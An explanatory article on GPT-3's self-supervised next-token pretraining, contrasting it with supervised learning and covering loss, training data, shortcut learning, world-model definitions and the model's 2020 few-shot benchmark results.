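# Self-supervised pretraining on web text as world modelling: how GPT-3 differs from supervised optimisation

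## What is self-supervised pretraining, and what was GPT-3 trained on?

GPT-3 is a language model that the company OpenAI built and described in 2020. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. GPT-3 does this with a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion. OpenAI set the weights by running the network over a large body of text, mostly from the web, and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. Nobody marked passages as true or false or supplied the right answers to exercises. Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised pretraining, and they call a network that has had no further training a base model.

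Researchers disagree about what a network learns in this way. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes two camps. One holds that a network trained to predict mimics its training data superficially, and the other that a powerful network may build a model of the processes that produced the data.

### Learning with and without labels

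Supervised learning uses inputs that people have paired with correct answers, called labelled targets. To build a classifier of film reviews, for example, someone marks several thousand reviews "positive" or "negative", and training then adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the marks. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels. For example, a shop might sort its customers into groups by what they buy, with no list of groups drawn up in advance. According to *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021), many unsupervised methods build a density estimator, a function that gives the probability of any possible item of data.

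Self-supervised learning also works from raw data, but it turns that data into questions with known answers. For example, we can hide the last word of "She poured some milk into her tea" and train the network to predict it. No one has to label the answer, because "tea" is already in the sentence. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* calls this kind of exercise a "pretext task" and the hidden answer a "pseudo-label", and defines self-supervised methods as those that generate pseudo-labels automatically. GPT-3's pretext task was to predict the next piece of text from everything before it.

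OpenAI's papers use the older word, "unsupervised". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, refers to "unsupervised pre-training". *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the GPT-2 paper, describes language modelling as "unsupervised distribution estimation", which is density estimation applied to text. This was ordinary usage. According to *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020), researchers by then applied "unsupervised" to any model that did not use manually collected labels, whatever other supervision it had.

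The shift from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" owes much to Yann LeCun, then the head of AI at Facebook. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake whose bulk is unsupervised learning, and in February 2019 he changed the term to "self-supervised" (Synced, 2019). In a talk covered in TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* (2020), he said the algorithms are "really akin to supervised learning" because they learn to fill in blanks. The comparison is fair, since training does involve a right answer for every prediction, which the word "unsupervised" obscures. But a method can be both, and *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, treats self-supervised methods as a subset of unsupervised ones.

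### Tokens, probabilities and loss

GPT-3 reads and predicts text as tokens. A token is a short word or part of a longer one, sometimes with a space or punctuation mark. OpenAI chose the tokens for GPT-2 by byte-pair encoding, which starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. As a result, common words become single tokens and rare words are split into several. Radford and colleagues noticed that this procedure wasted vocabulary entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they barred most merges between different types of character. The resulting vocabulary had 50,257 entries and could represent any string. GPT-3 kept this way of dividing text.

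A rule of probability then turns the probability of a whole text into a series of next-token predictions. For a text made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ,

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". The rule is exact. A network that gives a probability to each next token in every context has therefore also given a probability to every possible text. It can produce text as well: draw a token according to the probabilities, add it to the end, and run the network again on the longer text.

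Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, the standard textbook of the field, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives the next word a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the", 0.15 of being "your" and 0.08 of being "that". The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually comes next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the next word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits, and if it is "that", the loss is 3.64 bits. Each additional bit means the model gave the actual next word half the probability. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats instead, so 1.18 bits becomes 0.82 nats (one bit is 0.693 nats).

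After "all", the textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77, a loss of 0.38 bits. The pair "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and a total loss of 1.56 bits, or 0.78 bits per word. This kind of average over a large body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

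Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The network is a transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It first looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in the text and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer after another. In each layer, an operation called self-attention adds information from earlier positions to each position's vector, in proportions that depend on the vectors themselves. The vector for the word "she" can therefore include information about a person named forty words earlier. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses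 the final vector to score every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each of its vectors holds 12,288 numbers.

### From letter guessing to GPT-2

Long before GPT-3, people did a version of its prediction task by hand. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published by the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1951, described an experiment in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and is told the right letter after each mistake. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. In another version, the subject kept guessing each symbol until right, and got 79 of 102 on the first attempt. Errors were most common at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the thought could continue in more ways.

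Shannon wanted to measure the entropy of English, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor of it could reach. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits per symbol. Accounting for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.03, and accounting for the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.32. From the guessing experiments, Shannon estimated that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when up to 100 preceding letters are known. Most of the drop comes from what speakers know about words, idioms and grammar, knowledge they have but cannot list.

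Word vectors were the first widely used way of learning from raw text in this field, and the best-known kind is word2vec (2013). It gives each word a vector computed from the words that tend to occur near it, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The difference between two vectors can also reflect how the words are related. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example that the step from "Italy" to "Rome" may resemble the step from "France" to "Paris". Engineers then fed these vectors into a separate network for each task and trained that network on labelled examples.

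The next step was to pretrain the whole network, as Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues did in 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which presented the system now known as GPT-1. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, chosen mainly because books contain long unbroken stretches of text. The model reached a perplexity of 18.4, or about 4.2 bits per token. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on a smaller, chosen dataset. For each task, they used labelled examples and added one output layer to predict the label. The fine-tuned models beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks.

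Google's BERT, from the same year, followed the same two stages with a different pretext task. It was trained to recover hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin note that models trained this way are suited to classification, after fine-tuning on labels, but not to generating text. GPT-1 can generate text because it was trained to predict words from left to right.

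GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters in its largest version, dropped the fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues suspected that a large enough language model would learn tasks from text in which people happen to perform them, as when a journalist quotes a remark in French and then translates it. This required varied text. Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, had plenty, but much of it was unintelligible. So they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site, to select pages, and collected every page whose link had received at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. The resulting collection, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, after they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia.

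### GPT-3's training run

GPT-3 is in most respects a larger GPT-2. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and named the largest GPT-3. It can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once (its context window), so any earlier text in a document does not affect its predictions. Each update to GPT-3's weights used about 3.2 million tokens, so training took on the order of 100,000 updates. The team then tested the model on tasks described in its input, keeping the weights fixed.

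The text came from five collections:

| Collection | Share of training mix | Passes during training | Size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. WebText2 is a larger version of the dataset used to train GPT-2, and the two sets of books come from the internet.

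GPT-3 was trained on far less than the whole internet, though people often say otherwise. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes snapshots of the web that each contain billions of pages (Wollowski, 2025, *Large Language Models*). OpenAI took 41 monthly portions from 2016 to 2019, totalling 45 terabytes of compressed text, and cut them to 570 gigabytes, about one-eightieth of the original size. It did this by keeping documents that resembled reference collections it considered high quality and removing near-duplicates. Training covered less than half of the remaining text (0.44 of a pass).

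Brown and colleagues also chose how much of each collection to use. Wikipedia makes up well under 1% of the tokens in the five collections, but it supplied 3% of the training mix, and the network was trained on it more than three times. They accepted a little overfitting (memorising particular passages) in return for better text. They also tried to remove passages that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. A bug left some of them in, and a second training run would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the overlap instead.

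The training is still self-supervised because none of these decisions attaches an answer to an input. But they do bring in human judgement, through Reddit's voters and OpenAI's idea of a good document. *Position* argues that in image models, too, decisions about which data to keep build substantial human assumptions into training that people call unsupervised.

### What "world model" can mean

The idea of a world model predates modern computers. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the British psychologist Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by imitation. An engineer designing a bridge translates the situation into symbols, reasons with them, and translates the result back into a claim about the real bridge. Craik thought that the nervous system does something similar, and that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions.

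Such a model need not look like the thing it models. Craik's example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. It adds together oscillations of several frequencies, and their sum rises and falls as the tide does at a given place. The machine and the tide share what Craik called a "relation-structure". His proposal combines three things that later researchers have separated: an inner structure that parallels the outside world, correct predictions, and the ability to try out an action before taking it. "World model" has three senses, depending on which of these is stressed.

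In the representational sense, a network has a world model if it contains internal variables that track the state of whatever its input describes. Li and colleagues have given this a precise form. Let W be the world, and let α be the process of observation that turns the world into data, such as people writing reviews. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activity. The network contains a model M of the world if there is a simple function g that reads M off the internal activity, and if the result agrees with a simple description φ of the world itself:

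φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

Their example is a network that OpenAI trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The value of one neuron turned out to correlate with whether the reviewer was pleased. Here φ is a human reader's judgement of the reviewer's feelings, and g only reads that neuron's value. In most experiments g is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity.

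The function g has to be simple because an unrestricted g might do the modelling itself, and every network would then count as having a world model. Li and colleagues add that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the same facts directly from the input.

In the behavioural sense, a system has a world model if all its outputs fit one coherent state of affairs and its rules, whatever is inside the system. A program fails this test if it says that Oslo is north of Rome, Rome is north of Tunis, and Tunis is north of Oslo, because no map could make all three true. Li and colleagues reject this test as a definition, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a long table of move sequences, and few people would say that a lookup table has a model of the game. Someone who only needs reliable answers may reasonably care more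 about the outputs than about what is inside.

The action-conditioned sense of "world model" comes from robotics and reinforcement learning (training by reward). In this sense, a world model is a function that predicts the next state from a state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had a separate module that predicted future inputs from past inputs and actions. The narrow modern version is a learned transition function, T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where s is the state of the environment and a is the action, together with a prediction of the reward. An agent can use it to compare plans without carrying them out, as Craik's engineer does with bridges.

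*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It defines a world model in terms of the physical world, with all the senses as input. This definition excludes a text-only system like GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is contested whether language models have world models, and cites LeCun's view that models which generate text token by token lack them in principle.

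Much of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which it was not clear what people were arguing about. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber built a network that learned to simulate an agent's surroundings and called it a world model. Under Li and colleagues' representational definition, that network does not necessarily contain one.

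## How does predicting the next token differ from training on labelled answers?

### What the two methods share

A network that sorts film reviews and a network that predicts text can run almost the same training code. Both usually minimise the cross-entropy loss by gradient descent. For N labelled examples, where x is an input and y its label, the loss is

L(labels) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

and for a text of T tokens it is

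L(text) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

In the second formula, the next token replaces the label, and all the text before it replaces the input. In this sense, GPT-3 is a classifier with 50,257 classes. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares the two losses and identifies one major difference. A classifier's examples are independent, whereas the predictions within a text are correlated because each shares most of its context with the previous one.

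### Where they part

In supervised learning, someone chooses a question before training starts. Whoever builds a review classifier decides that sentiment matters, that it has two values, and that a mixed review must be given one of them. LeCun (2019) describes this in a lecture slide as "predicting human-supplied data". People also write web text, but they write it for their own readers and purposes. An engineer can train a network on that text without knowing which questions the network will later answer.

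The two methods also estimate different things. A classifier estimates a single conditional distribution, p(y | x), and has no estimate of how likely the review x was in the first place. Researchers call this approach discriminative, and they call a model of the whole data generative. Suppose a web page prints a review x followed by a verdict y. A language model's loss on that page is

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

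The last term is exactly the classifier's loss. The language model also has to predict the review that comes before the verdict. Because text can also state the task, one model of text can represent many conditional distributions. Radford and colleagues write the general goal as p(output | input, task). Their example is a sequence made of the instruction "translate to french", an English text and its French version.

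A classifier's verdict on one review has no effect on the next, whereas each token a language model generates becomes part of its next input. During training, however, the network always receives the real preceding text, a practice called teacher forcing, so in use it may face text containing its own mistakes, which it never saw in training. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, quantify the usual worry about such errors. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%. They think this argument misses the deeper problem because it assumes that training has produced an accurate predictor, in which case a second program could find and correct the errors. The calculation also assumes that there is only one right answer, which is true of a sum but not of most prose.

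People intend a label to be correct, while the next token is only what somebody wrote. A model minimises expected cross-entropy when its probabilities equal the true frequencies. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) starts from this standard result. Suppose that 70 of every 100 pages with a certain sentence about a battle give the right year and 30 give the same wrong one. The ideal predictor assigns the wrong year a probability of 0.3. A classifier would do the same if 30% of its labels were wrong, so the difference comes from the data and not from the loss. People who pay for labels try to remove errors, whereas a web corpus keeps errors, jokes and fiction in roughly the proportions in which people published them.

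### One film review, trained both ways

Suppose someone labels the review "The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through" as "positive". The classifier processes the whole review and outputs one probability. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.32 bits, and the whole adjustment to the weights comes from comparing that probability with the label. When half of the reviews in the training set are positive, the label carries one bit of information.

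Next-token training turns the sentence "The plot is thin, but I laughed all the way through." into about 13 predictions, roughly one for each word and punctuation mark. After "The plot is", the model should give high probability to words that people use about plots, such as "thin", "clever" or "predictable". After "thin,", both "but" and "and" are plausible, and the better guess depends on whether the writer is about to change direction. Predicting "laughed" after "but I" is easier with some idea of what could make up for a thin plot. After "laughed all the way", both "through" and "to the bank" are plausible. Some of these predictions involve sentiment, and others involve grammar or idiom.

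None of the 13 targets is the review's sentiment, but we can recover it as a sentence completion. Saunshi and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" after the review. This works poorly because most of the probability goes to words that begin a new sentence, such as "The". Adding "This movie is" and then comparing adjectives like "good" and "boring" works better.

One experiment used a small GPT-2, with its weights unchanged, to classify the sentiment of a standard set of sentences from film reviews. A simple weighted sum of the model's probabilities for one or two words per class classified 78.7% of the sentences correctly. Using up to 30 words raised this to 82.6%, and adding a prompt raised it to 85.4%. A weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the model's final internal vector reached 87.5%, and fine-tuning the whole network on labels reached 91.4%. All of these methods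 used about 6,900 labelled sentences, but the weighted sums used them only to choose a weight for each word or number. Most of the information the classifier needed was already in the network after training on text alone.

### How many bits do the targets hold?

In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) uses a version of his cake analogy for intelligence to compare how much information a model must predict per sample in three kinds of learning. Reinforcement learning is the cherry, with a reward that supplies "a few bits for some samples". Supervised learning is the icing, at 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. Predicting any part of the input from any other part is the cake itself, at millions of bits per sample (he had video frames in mind). LeCun reasoned that the number of examples a large network needs depends on how much information it must predict for each one.

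He credits an older form of the argument to Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. Setting all the synapses from experience would take about 10⁵ constraints per second, and Hinton thought only perceptual input could supply that many.

Researchers trained most image classifiers of the 2010s on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Its standard version has 1.28 million training images, each with one of 1,000 labels.

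| | ImageNet labels | GPT-3's training text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of targets | 1.28 million | 300 billion |
| Possible values of each target | 1,000 | 50,257 |
| Most information per target | 10 bits | 15.6 bits |
| Most information in total | 13 million bits | 4.7 trillion bits |

The second total is about 370,000 times the first, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of targets. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so 13 million bits would be less than one bit per 10,000 weights, while 4.7 trillion bits is 27 bits per weight.

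These totals are upper limits. The amount learned must be far lower, because the totals are calculated as if every value of the target were equally likely, and text is much more predictable than that. Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3's perplexity at 20.5, or 4.4 bits per word, on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Repetition lowers the amount further. Roughly a fifth of the 300 billion tokens were text that the network had already processed, judging by the sizes of the five collections and the number of passes made over each.

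The part of the text that a network cannot predict does not amount to knowledge either. A random ten-digit telephone number contains 33 bits, but learning it doesn't help predict any other page. LeCun's own slide includes the warning "But these are unreliable bits!" The fall in a network's loss on text it has not processed before is a better measure of what it has learned about the regularities of text. That figure still combines spelling, page layout and stock phrases with whatever a user may care about, while the single bit in a sentiment label is about exactly the question someone wanted answered. The comparison makes it plausible that web text contains enough information to train a network of GPT-3's size and that ImageNet-sized sets of labels do not, but it doesn't show how much of that information is useful for any particular task.

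### Shortcuts

A classifier only has to tell its classes apart, so it can ignore anything the label does not require. As a result, it often learns a shortcut, which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and it did no better than chance once the researchers moved the shapes.

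The same thing happens in practice. Image classifiers have failed to recognise cows on a beach because cows in the training photographs stood on grass. One system for detecting pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal marker on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages a classifier to stop learning once it has found a simple feature that works. If nearly all the training reviews that mention a certain director are positive, relying on the director's name brings the loss on those reviews close to zero, so further training does little to make the classifier use the rest of the text.

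Brown and colleagues justified GPT-3's design partly by arguing that models have more potential to exploit spurious correlations when they are more expressive and their training data is narrower. Fine-tuning a very large model on one small dataset meets both conditions, so its benchmark scores may exaggerate its real ability. A model that works from a written instruction never trains on the task's own dataset, so it cannot learn that dataset's quirks. They acknowledged that it could still learn spurious correlations that run through the whole pretraining corpus.

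It might seem that predicting every word would prevent shortcuts altogether, since no single feature can predict a whole review. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, put a version of this idea to the test with online comments, which a model had to classify as toxic or not. In this dataset, mentions of certain demographic groups are a misleading clue to the label. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on all the comments and also on the group of comments where the model did worst. They trained the same network in three ways:

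| What the network learned to predict | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, and then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The last method classified a comment by putting each label in front of it and choosing the one that made the comment more probable. This greatly improved results for the worst-performing group but lowered overall accuracy. Predicting the comment before the label, the order in which GPT-3 would usually process a review and its verdict, made no difference. The network learned to model the comments but still used the shortcut to predict the label.

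That result counts against the simple idea that modelling the input cures shortcuts, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-3. The networks were small and trained from scratch on this one dataset, so the experiment does not test the effect of broad data. Web text also sometimes puts a rating before the review, which gives a language model some practice at the task in the last row. The advantage of that task has limits. In simulations, Li, Kumar and Pathak found that the generative method beat the ordinary classifier when the genuine clue was consistent but did worse when the clue was noisy.

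*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict a text from its label with ordinary classifiers, using 2,835 training runs on nine text datasets, including film reviews. Among the 12-layer models, the text-predicting ones did better when there were few labelled examples, but their advantage shrank as the number grew. They were also more sensitive to missing text. Randomly deleting 38% of the tokens cut their score by 10%, while ordinary classifiers could lose 51% before their score fell that much.

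Large pretrained models do show the corpus-wide correlations that Brown and colleagues had named as an exception. When they tested GPT-3 with openings such as "The detective was a", a word for a man was more likely to follow than a word for a woman for 83% of 388 occupations. This pattern may accurately predict web text, but it becomes a shortcut when someone uses the model to work out which person in a sentence "she" refers to.

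*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports a test in which Meta's language model Llama-70B had to extract patients' drug use from clinical notes with no training on the task. The false-positive rate was 66% for notes that recorded drinking and 29% for notes that recorded none. Three worked examples in the prompt lowered the rates to 48% and 12%, but the gap remained. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate drinking with drug use during pretraining. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models also rely on spurious links between a sentence's syntax and its subject area, which users can exploit to get around a model's refusals.

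Next-token training can even create a shortcut that the task does not contain. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's example, a map has several roads leading out from a central point, and the network must list the stops on the way to a given destination. The problem is easy if you work back from the destination. But teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier stops during training, so the network learns to find each later stop by looking up which one the map connects to the stop before it. Only the first stop requires looking ahead, and that single token provides too weak a signal for the network to learn how to choose it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unconscious cues. Transformers and a newer design called Mamba both failed on new maps of the same kind as those in training. Training the network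 to predict several tokens ahead solved the problem in some settings.

Training a model to predict broad text protects it from learning the quirks of a single labelled dataset. It does not protect the model from learning misleading associations that are common across the web, and it introduces a weakness in tasks that require planning ahead.

### Is the best predictor also the best answerer?

Radford and colleagues had a more formal reason to expect that GPT-2 would learn tasks from raw text. Suppose the training text includes worked examples of a task, such as English sentences followed by their French translations. A supervised learner would have a loss only on the French tokens. The language model's loss covers those same tokens and all the others:

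L(text) = (1/T) × (sum over the answer tokens + sum over all other tokens)

The true conditional distribution gives the lowest possible expected loss at every position, so minimising the total loss doesn't require trading one position off against another, as minimising a sum usually does. The global minimum of the unsupervised objective is therefore also a global minimum of the supervised one. The reverse does not hold, since a model could translate perfectly and predict everything else badly.

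The argument is valid, but it requires the task to occur in the data, because the loss doesn't constrain predictions in contexts that never appear there. The answers in the data also have to match those a labeller would give. This is true by construction if the text consists of labelled examples, but uncertain if it comes from the open web.

The network also needs enough capacity to represent the true distribution, which GPT-3, strictly speaking, lacks. It computes its 50,257 scores from a vector of 12,288 numbers. Saunshi and colleagues prove that when the vector has fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, even perfect training guarantees only that certain combinations of the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Whenever capacity is insufficient, the network again has to trade off predicting answers against predicting other text.

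The last condition is that training reaches the minimum. Radford and colleagues identified this as the real difficulty in their setting, which they called "slightly toy". In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large language models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. GPT-2 was still underfitting its training text when they stopped training it.

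How much the shortfall matters depends on how rare the answers are. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a yes-or-no question, with "yes" and "no" equally common. A model that predicts all other text as well as possible but gives "yes" and "no" equal probability every time loses one bit per answer compared with a model that knows the answers. That averages 0.001 bits per token over the whole text. If the total loss is around 4 bits per token, this is one part in 4,000, so a model could get extremely close to the lowest possible loss without learning to answer the questions at all.

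Saunshi and colleagues turn this into a general bound for tasks that a weighted sum of next-word probabilities can solve:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is how far the model's loss exceeds the best possible, and γ is the share of the text that resembles the task. The term τ is the loss that would remain even with perfect next-word probabilities, and B is the largest weight in the sum, which must be bigger when the words that indicate the answer are rare. If γ falls from 1 to 0.001, the square root grows by a factor of about 32. This is a worst case, in which all of the model's excess error falls on the one task. Saunshi and colleagues expect the errors to be spread more evenly in practice, so that the excess error is no greater on a rare task than on any other text. We can't tell from the theory which of these happens in a given network, so finding out whether GPT-3 learned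 a particular task requires testing it.

Giving important tokens more weight would reduce the problem, but GPT-3's loss does not do this. If "the" and the name of a capital city each had a probability of 0.25, each would add 2 bits to the loss. Brown and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since the objective "weights every token equally" and does not distinguish what is important to predict. They point to T5, a Google model that scored 50.1% on a set of trivia questions after ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, and 60.5% with additional pretraining aimed at question answering. GPT-3's training did favour some sources. Because it repeated Wikipedia, a Wikipedia token had on average nearly eight times the influence of a Common Crawl token, though tokens within the same document had equal weight.

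Other researchers have tried unequal weights. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) surveys methods including one that gives more weight to tokens the model is unsure about and another that trains only on tokens a second model rates as useful. Its own method sets the weights from word statistics of the corpus. But uncertainty alone is a poor guide to a token's value. *VCORE* (2025), which deals with fine-tuning, points out that many predictions are too easy for a network to learn anything from and that others are hopelessly ambiguous. With equal weighting, engineers at least don't have to decide in advance what the network will need.

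That choice can have a very large effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) identified the medical tokens in a body of educational web text, replaced them with a placeholder and left them out of the loss. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. These models scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology and other subjects. Removing whole medical documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting the computation about thirtyfold.

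## How could GPT-3 do tasks it was given no labelled training set for?

### Tasks that occur in web text by accident

Ordinary web pages contain worked examples of many tasks, though their writers didn't intend them as training data. Radford and colleagues found sentences throughout WebText that put French and English side by side. On one page, a man complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". Another page quotes a Canadian candidate's post in French and then translates it. A third explains that "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" means "Patented without government warranty". A network that can translate gives a higher probability to the second half of such passages, so learning to translate lowers its loss a little.

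GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French, because Radford and colleagues had tried to remove pages that were not in English. That was roughly one five-hundredth of the French normally used to train translation systems without paired sentences. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2 had been trained on far less French than English, and it scored only 5 from English to French, slightly worse than translating word by word from a bilingual word list.

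Summaries also occur on the web, often after the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Given a news article followed by "TL;DR:", GPT-2 continued with something like a summary. Without those characters its average score fell by 6.4 points, so the cue changed what it wrote. The summaries were poor, though. They scored only slightly higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and they confused details such as how many cars had crashed.

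### Prompts with no, one or several examples

The text that a user gives a model to continue is called a prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt, which differ in how many solved examples they contain. To translate "cheese" into French, the prompts might look like this:

| Setting | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French: cheese = |
| One-shot | Translate English to French: bread = pain, cheese = |
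| Few-shot | Translate English to French: bread = pain, milk = lait, apple = pomme, cheese = |

The right continuation is "fromage" each time. A real few-shot prompt usually held between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the context window. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers attached each possible answer to the prompt in turn and compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the answers.

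No weights change in any of these settings, so the next prompt starts from the same network. The examples in a prompt affect the answer through self-attention, as any earlier text does. Brown and colleagues called this use of examples "in-context learning". Fine-tuning, by contrast, adjusts the weights and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

### GPT-3's scores in 2020

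GPT-3's results on general-knowledge questions varied widely. The table compares them with those of T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that had been fine-tuned on each set of questions. Both models had to answer without looking anything up.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Fine-tuned T5-11B | T5-11B with extra pretraining for questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
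| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 50.1 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 36.6 |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat both fine-tuned versions of T5 without any examples. On Natural Questions it scored lower than both even with many examples, although it improved on GPT-2's 4.1%. GPT-3 also had 16 times as many parameters as T5-11B, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. On WebQuestions, adding examples to the prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's score. A few dozen questions and answers cannot supply the facts needed to answer hundreds of others, so those facts must already have been in the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest that the gain was large because the questions or the expected style of answer were unfamiliar to the model.

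LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, shows how examples can make a task clearer. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the missing word must end the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote few-shot prompts as fill-in-the-blank exercises. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several, while the previous best was 68.0%. The score perhaps fell with one example because one is too few to establish the pattern.

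GPT-3 did badly at comparing two sentences. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in both, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, while a fine-tuned BERT-Large scored 69.6%. In ANLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The smaller models in the GPT-3 family performed at chance, about 33%. The full model did somewhat better in the test's third round, where it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best existing system. Brown and colleagues suspected that these weak results were partly due to GPT-3 processing text from left to right, since models such as BERT can use the words on both sides of a given word.

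GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic, which was less expected of a text predictor. With 50 examples in the prompt, it solved all the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit ones and about a quarter of the four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems.

### Were the answers in the training text?

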